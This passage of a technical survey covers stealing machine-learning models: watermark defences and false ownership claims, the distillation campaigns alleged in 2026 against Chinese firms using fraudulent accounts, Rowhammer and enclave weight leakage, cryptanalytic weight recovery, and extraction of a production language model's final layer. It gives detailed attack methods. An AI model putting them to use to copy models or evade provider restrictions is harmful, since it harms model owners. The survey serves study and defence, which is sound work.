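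MEA-Defender, presented at the Symposium in 2024, builds its watermark inputs from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, Lv and colleagues combined pictures of aeroplanes and cars in a particular way and trained the target model to label the result as a bird. The training also keeps the model's scores for these composites close to its scores for real aeroplanes and cars. A thief who copies the target's behaviour on aeroplanes, cars and birds therefore tends to copy the watermark too. To make the watermark hard to find, they also trained the target to label aeroplanes and cars combined in any other way as one of those two classes.

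To test a suspect model, the owner sends it at least 1,000 composites and counts how many it labels "bird". Lv and colleagues treat more than 30% as evidence of theft, a threshold they set by testing models with and without the watermark. The watermarked targets labeled 100% of the composites "bird", and substitutes copied from ordinary classifiers averaged 82.84%. When the substitute had a different architecture from the target, the average was 64.04%. Composites made in the wrong way were labeled "bird" only about 5% of the time.

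The watermark fails if the service returns only hard labels, so a service that withholds its scores to hinder copying would lose this watermark. Lv and colleagues reply that copies made from labels are generally worse, but the table above shows a loss of less than two points on CIFAR-10, which they used for many of their tests. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) examines why such watermarks fail with hard labels.

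A thief can also try to remove the watermark from the copy. Further training left the watermark's success rate at about 81% on average. Deleting 80% of the network's connections left it at about 70% and badly damaged some of the copies. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) introduces a more targeted attack, which cut success rates by at least 88.79% on existing watermarking benchmarks. A cut of that size would take every result reported for MEA-Defender below the 30% threshold the owner needs to make a case. The paper also proposes a replacement watermark that kept a success rate of at least 70.15% under this attack.

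A dishonest model owner can also falsely accuse others of theft. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that an accuser can prepare inputs that make an independently trained model give the answers expected of a stolen one. The inputs are adversarial examples, which often work on models other than the one they were made for. The false claims succeeded against every ownership-checking scheme that fitted the researchers' general description, and one of them wrongly identified Amazon's Rekognition service as a stolen model.

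Lv and colleagues considered a thief who adds a second watermark and claims to be the owner. In their test, the thief's mark fell to 7.4% during the copying, while the real owner's was at 74.4%. But this does not help an innocent developer whom a dishonest owner accuses. A high score on the test should count for little unless someone neutral has checked how the accuser made the inputs. Even a sound test helps only if the owner can find and query the copy, so a watermark cannot expose a thief who uses the copy privately.

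### Whether a faithful copy is worth as much as the original

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* that high fidelity does not make a theft complete, because many different substitutes can agree with the target equally often and still make different predictions for individual people. They stole small networks trained on US census data to predict income, employment and whether someone had moved house. They then made 5,000 variants of each substitute by switching off a few neurons at random, and repeated this at ten rates between 1% and 10%.

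At rates up to 3%, where fidelity was very high, between 20% and 74% of people in the income task received a different prediction from at least one variant. In the moving task, the share ranged from 40% to 100%. These shares depend on how many variants one makes. If each of 5,000 variants disagreed with the original substitute about a random 0.1% of people, about 99% of people (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) would receive a different prediction from at least one variant.

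A thief deploys only one copy, so a better measure is how much a single variant's predictions can differ from the original substitute's. For the variant that differed most, predictions changed for 8% to 10% of people in the income task, 4% to 5% in the employment task, and close to zero in the moving task. Baltz and colleagues also found that measures of fairness between Black and white people varied among the variants.

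If a bank used a stolen model to judge applicants, a disagreement with the target about one applicant in ten would matter, because the bank could not assume that the owner's fairness tests apply to its copy. But disagreement alone doesn't make a copy less valuable, since the copy may be right where the target is wrong. An owner who retrains a model from scratch also gets one that disagrees with the original on some inputs. Fidelity is a poor substitute for measuring the copy's accuracy and its performance in the thief's own tests, which determine its value.

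### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

Governments now worry about language models being copied this way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on answers from its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
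|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in these attributions, which it bases on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation by other companies. It described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records. OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, the company told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

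The US government followed in April with a White House memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. MeriTalk reports that the advisory puts the total at billions of tokens (units of text) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, and lists variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation,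 according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models, but it objects to the fake accounts and to the breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) raised the question of what separates theft from standard industry practice.

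These campaigns differ from the laboratory attacks in what they try to copy. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so researchers can count how often a copy agrees with the original. A language model can answer the same question well in many ways, and a competitor gains little by reproducing Claude's wording. According to Anthropic, the companies concentrated on a few valuable skills. In some exchanges, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers rather than as a model to imitate. Such grades can serve as the reward when another model learns by trial and error. DeepSeek also had Claude write replies suited to Chinese censorship, which Anthropic thinks were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from forbidden topics. Anthropic also expects copies to lack Claude's safeguards. Because the companies wanted Claude's capabilities rather than an exact copy, a fidelity score would be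 a poor measure of their success.

The defences only partly apply to services that sell text. Distorting class scores doesn't help them, although Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. Monitoring queries seems to have worked better than one might expect from the theorem. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, but Anthropic looked for repetitive prompts and coordinated activity across many accounts, and combined this with information about who was behind them. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training.

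It is harder to establish how much the campaigns achieved. Anthropic attributes the Chinese companies' rapid progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models, but offers no measurement. In the laboratory, a researcher can train the substitute again without the target's answers and compare the two versions, but only the accused companies could run that test on their models.

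## Recovering the weights from hardware or from queries

An attacker who wants a model's weights can try to read them from the machine that runs it or calculate them from its answers to queries. Reading them requires some access to the machine and has worked only partially on networks with millions of weights. Calculating them requires only queries and can be accurate to a few billionths, but it has worked on much smaller networks and the answers have to be very precise.

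### Leaking bits from memory

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), presented at the Symposium in 2022, recovered weights from a computer's memory. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the target model and already knows the model's architecture.

The attack relies on Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells disturbs the neighbouring rows and can flip weak cells from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Whether a weak cell flips depends on the bits next to it. If a weak cell in the attacker's own memory lies next to a bit of the target's weights, the attacker can trigger the effect, check whether the cell flipped, and infer that bit.

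The target's weights were 8-bit numbers, and the first bit of each is the most useful. In the usual encoding, such a number lies between −128 and 127. If the first bit is 0, it lies between 0 and 127, and if the second bit is 1, between 64 and 127. The attacker trains a substitute whose weights have to stay within these ranges, using the objective

loss(data, w) + λ‖w − m‖

where m contains the midpoints of the ranges and λ sets how strongly training pulls the weights towards them. Weights with all eight bits known stay fixed. The attacker in the tests had about 8% of the training data, with labels, but never saw the target's answers.

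After 4,000 rounds of the attack on ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million weights, Rakin and colleagues had recovered about 90% of the weights' first bits, or roughly 11.5% of all the bits. When they also collected the other bits, they fully recovered 55% to 63% of the weights in each layer. The table shows the accuracy of the substitutes on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Target | Substitute, no leaked bits | With first bits (10.4 days) | With all recovered bits (17.3 days) |
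|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.16% | 72.68% | 88.65% | 89.15% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.11% | 72.59% | 89.42% | 88.02% |
| VGG-11 | 89.96% | 70.90% | 79.84% | 84.67% |

However, the baseline without leaked bits is weak. On another network, WideResNet-28, the substitute built with leaked bits reached 90.35% accuracy, but Rakin and colleagues list other training methods for small datasets that reached between 86.51% and 93.2% without leaked bits. An attacker might therefore get much of the improvement in the table just by using a better training method.

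The leaked bits helped more with adversarial attacks on the target. For ResNet-18, the target was 62.58% accurate on adversarial examples made with the baseline substitute, but only 2.21% accurate on those made with the first-bit substitute. An attacker with the exact weights could reduce its accuracy to zero.

The test machine was a desktop with DDR3, an older type of memory. Encrypting the weights in memory would stop the leak, and some processors can do this by running a program inside a secure area. Rakin and colleagues note that this slows the program down and that large networks may not fit in that area.

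### Models only partly shielded by secure hardware

Such a secure area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It could also protect models that run on phones, where the user controls the device and could otherwise copy the weights. But running a whole network inside an enclave can be about 50 times slower, so several designs run only part of the network there and the rest on a faster graphics processor (GPU).

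*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the Symposium in 2024, tested five such designs. The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture as the target, replaces the corresponding weights with the target's exposed ones, and trains the result on labels from the target. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the training set. This works because developers often start from a public model, so its weights are a good guess for the hidden ones.

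The results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 were:

| Inside the enclave | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.94% |
| Largest 1% of weights and the ReLU layers (Magnitude) | 89.92% |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.61% |
| ReLU layers, with the other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 91.58% |
| Everything trained on private data (TEESlice) | 31.40% |
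| Whole model | 19.88% |

TEESlice is Zhang and colleagues' own proposal. ShadowNet, presented at the Symposium in 2023, did no better on average than leaving the model unprotected. It disguises the exposed weights by transforming and reordering them, but the attacker could undo this for 95% of the weights by using the public model as a guide.

Putting more of the network into the enclave helps, but the amount needed is hard to predict. In the four designs that allow this, matching the security of a fully shielded model required running between 82% and 95% of the computation there on average. In one design, the same architecture needed 39% for one dataset and 100% for another.

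Zhang and colleagues attribute the leakage to splitting the network after training. Training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so any part left outside the enclave reveals something. TEESlice splits the network before training. A public model stays outside the enclave, unchanged, and the developer trains small additional pieces that run only inside it. These pieces and the ReLU layers accounted for about 5% of the computation, and the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

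The GPU still has to process intermediate values that depend on the private pieces. The enclave hides such a value h by adding a random number r. For a linear layer g,

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

so the enclave can send h + r to the GPU and subtract g(r), which it knows in advance, from the result. In tests on a desktop computer, TEESlice ran 6 to 47 times as fast as a fully shielded model, but at only 8% to 71% of the speed of an unprotected one.

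The study assumes that the enclave is secure and leaves out known side-channel attacks on enclaves. Even a perfectly secure enclave has to return answers, which an attacker can use to train a substitute model or, in some cases, to calculate the weights.

### Calculating weights from changes in slope

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares a neural network to a cipher, with the network's weights as the secret key. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to keep its key secret even when an attacker can choose the messages it encrypts, but nobody designs neural networks to meet this standard.

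The attack, presented at CRYPTO, works on ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network is either on or off, and while none of them switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input. A neuron switches when its own input passes through zero, and the slope of the network's output then changes abruptly. A network input where this happens is called a critical point.

A network with two inputs and one neuron shows how much a critical point reveals:

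f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 6) + 1

The attacker knows the form of the function but not its five numbers. With x₂ fixed at 0, the output stays at 1 until x₁ reaches 2 and then rises by 6 per unit. A binary search finds this critical point, x = (2, 0). The attacker then takes a small step ε in both directions along a line Δ and calculates the change in slope:

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε = v · |w·Δ|

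Here w stands for the neuron's incoming weights and v for its outgoing weight. With ε = 0.1 and f(x) = 1, the measurements are:

| Direction Δ | f(x + εΔ) | f(x − εΔ) | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 4 |

The first two rows show that w₁ is three times as large as w₂ in absolute value. The third row shows 6 − 2 = 4 instead of the 6 + 2 = 8 that matching signs would give, so the signs are opposite and the weights are proportional to (3, −1). The neuron's input is zero at (2, 0), so the bias is −6 on the same scale.

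Reversing all three signs, to (−3, 1, 6), would put the critical points in the same places, so the attacker has to find out which side the neuron is active on. Here the output is flat for x₁ below 2, so the neuron is off there and the signs are correct. The output in this flat region is the constant, 1. Then f(3, 0) = 7 gives 3v + 1 = 7, so v = 2. Any other positive scale would have given a functionally equivalent network.

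In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its outputs and uses them as inputs to recover the second layer in the same way. The search for critical points finds points from neurons in every layer. To sort them, the attacker calculates weights from each point as if it belonged to the current layer. Points from the same neuron in that layer give matching weights, while points from deeper layers give inconsistent ones.

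Small errors grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to make the third unrecoverable. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer before moving on. Their results include the following networks, with the number of inputs first, then the neurons in each hidden layer and the single output:

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in the output | Largest error in a weight |
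|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | about 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | about 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The first of these networks recognises handwritten digits, and the attack on it took less than an hour. The earlier direct recovery by Jagielski and colleagues needed fewer queries, about 1.2 million, on a network of this size, but some of the weights it recovered were wrong by almost 0.3.

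This precision depends on conditions that favor the attacker, who knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives the raw output at full 64-bit precision. The attacker must also find each neuron's sign, and can do this one neuron at a time only if the layers get narrower in a suitable way. Otherwise the attacker has to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ of them.

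### Larger networks and hard labels

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023), presented at EUROCRYPT 2024, removed the search through combinations of signs. At a critical point, the attacker nudges the input in a direction that affects one neuron much more than the others, then nudges it the opposite way. The output tends to change more when the neuron is on, because a neuron that is off blocks the change. Other neurons add noise, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 points and compares the results.

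They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The test covered only finding the signs, not recovering the whole network from queries alone. In theory, the whole attack takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons instead of exponentially.

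A service that returns only a hard label hides the slopes these attacks measure, but an attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can follow the boundary to find these bends and calculate weights from them. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced an attack for this setting, but it took exponential time and worked only on limited types of network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), which appeared at EUROCRYPT 2025, claimed an attack that runs in polynomial time.

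Ito, Miura and Todo dispute this claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). The polynomial estimate assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron without too many queries. But a neuron that is always on produces no bends, and the bends of a neuron that switches off for one input in a million are very hard to find.

In a CRYPTO 2026 paper, Ito and colleagues looked for such neurons in 20-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The rate at which a layer's most extreme neurons switched fell roughly exponentially with depth. Always-off neurons do no harm, because they contribute nothing to the output. But when the researchers left out a single always-on neuron in the ninth layer, the weights they calculated for the tenth were wrong, and collecting more bends did not remove the error.

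Canales-Martínez and colleagues had considered this problem and thought it minor. They found no always-on neurons in their trained networks and expected the next layer to absorb the effect of any that did occur. Their main test network had eight hidden layers, so the two findings are compatible. The evidence against polynomial time is experimental and comes from plain networks that are unusually deep for their type, so it does not prove that every deep network has this problem.

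Ito and colleagues also offer a way to handle always-on neurons. An always-on neuron passes on its input unchanged, so its effect on the next layer is a linear function of the layer before. The attacker can calculate this combined effect from bends in the next layer, without needing any from the neuron itself. In tests on networks with up to 13 always-on neurons in one layer, this recovered their combined weights almost exactly.

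The copy is correct as long as the always-on neurons stay on and the always-off neurons stay off. If there are n always-on and m always-off neurons, and each switches with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. With 20 such neurons in total and an ε of one in a million, that probability is at least 99.998%.

Ito and colleagues call their own attack and the earlier one "entirely theoretical" because both assume that the attacker can locate each bend without numerical error. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses how to combine these separate parts into a complete attack.

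### Networks of unknown shape

The attacks so far assume a known architecture, which an attacker might get from a side channel such as the one in TPUXtract. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover the architecture from queries instead. The attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and runs part of the weight recovery each time. If the guess is too high, the weights calculated for the next layer end in one zero for each extra neuron, so guessing five for a layer of three neurons produces two zeros.

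A separate test of the guessed width uses the signs. If the width is correct, exactly one of two small changes to a neuron leaves the output the same, while if the guess is too low, neither does. Shen and colleagues carried out complete attacks on various fully connected ReLU networks, which they believe are the first on deep networks of unknown architecture. They conclude that keeping the architecture secret is not a promising defence, though their attacker still needs the raw output. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

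Query attacks have reached networks of about a million weights, if recovering only the signs counts. DeepSteal targeted a ResNet-18 with about nine times as many weights, but produced only an approximate copy.

The conditions these attacks need suggest several defences. The method depends on abrupt changes in slope, so it does not work on networks with smooth activation functions. Less precise outputs make the changes harder to measure, although a paper cited in *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) argues that rounding is "not a free defense". A developer could also train the neurons in a layer to have similar weights, which would make it harder to tell which critical points belong to the same neuron. This defence is limited because neurons with identical weights and biases could be replaced by a single neuron.

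### The last layer of a commercial language model

These methods are far from able to recover a whole large language model, but part of one can be easy to recover. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, ICML 2024) targets the final layer. A language model turns its input text into a list of numbers h, whose length is the hidden width. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

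Suppose the hidden width is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens, with

logits = (h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂, 2h₁ − h₂)

Three different prompts might produce these answers:

| Prompt | Hidden values (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The logits for C are those for B minus those for A. Every further answer will also be a combination of those for A and B, so the stacked answers have rank 2, which is the hidden width. For a real model, the attacker collects more answers than the largest plausible width and counts how many are linearly independent. Rounding in the answers makes this count slightly inexact, so in practice the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the size of the independent components.

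The answers also reveal W, up to a linear transformation. If the logits for A and B form the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where H contains the two sets of hidden values. The attacker knows Q but not H. Replacing W with WH and every h with H⁻¹h leaves all the logits unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell from the logits alone which version the service uses.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

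The attack leaves the rest of the model hidden, including the number of layers and all the weights that turn a prompt into h, so a thief with only the final matrix cannot run the model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists the last layer among the "isolated components" that researchers have managed to steal. The width is still useful to a competitor because it is one of the main choices in a model's design and gives a clue to the model's size.
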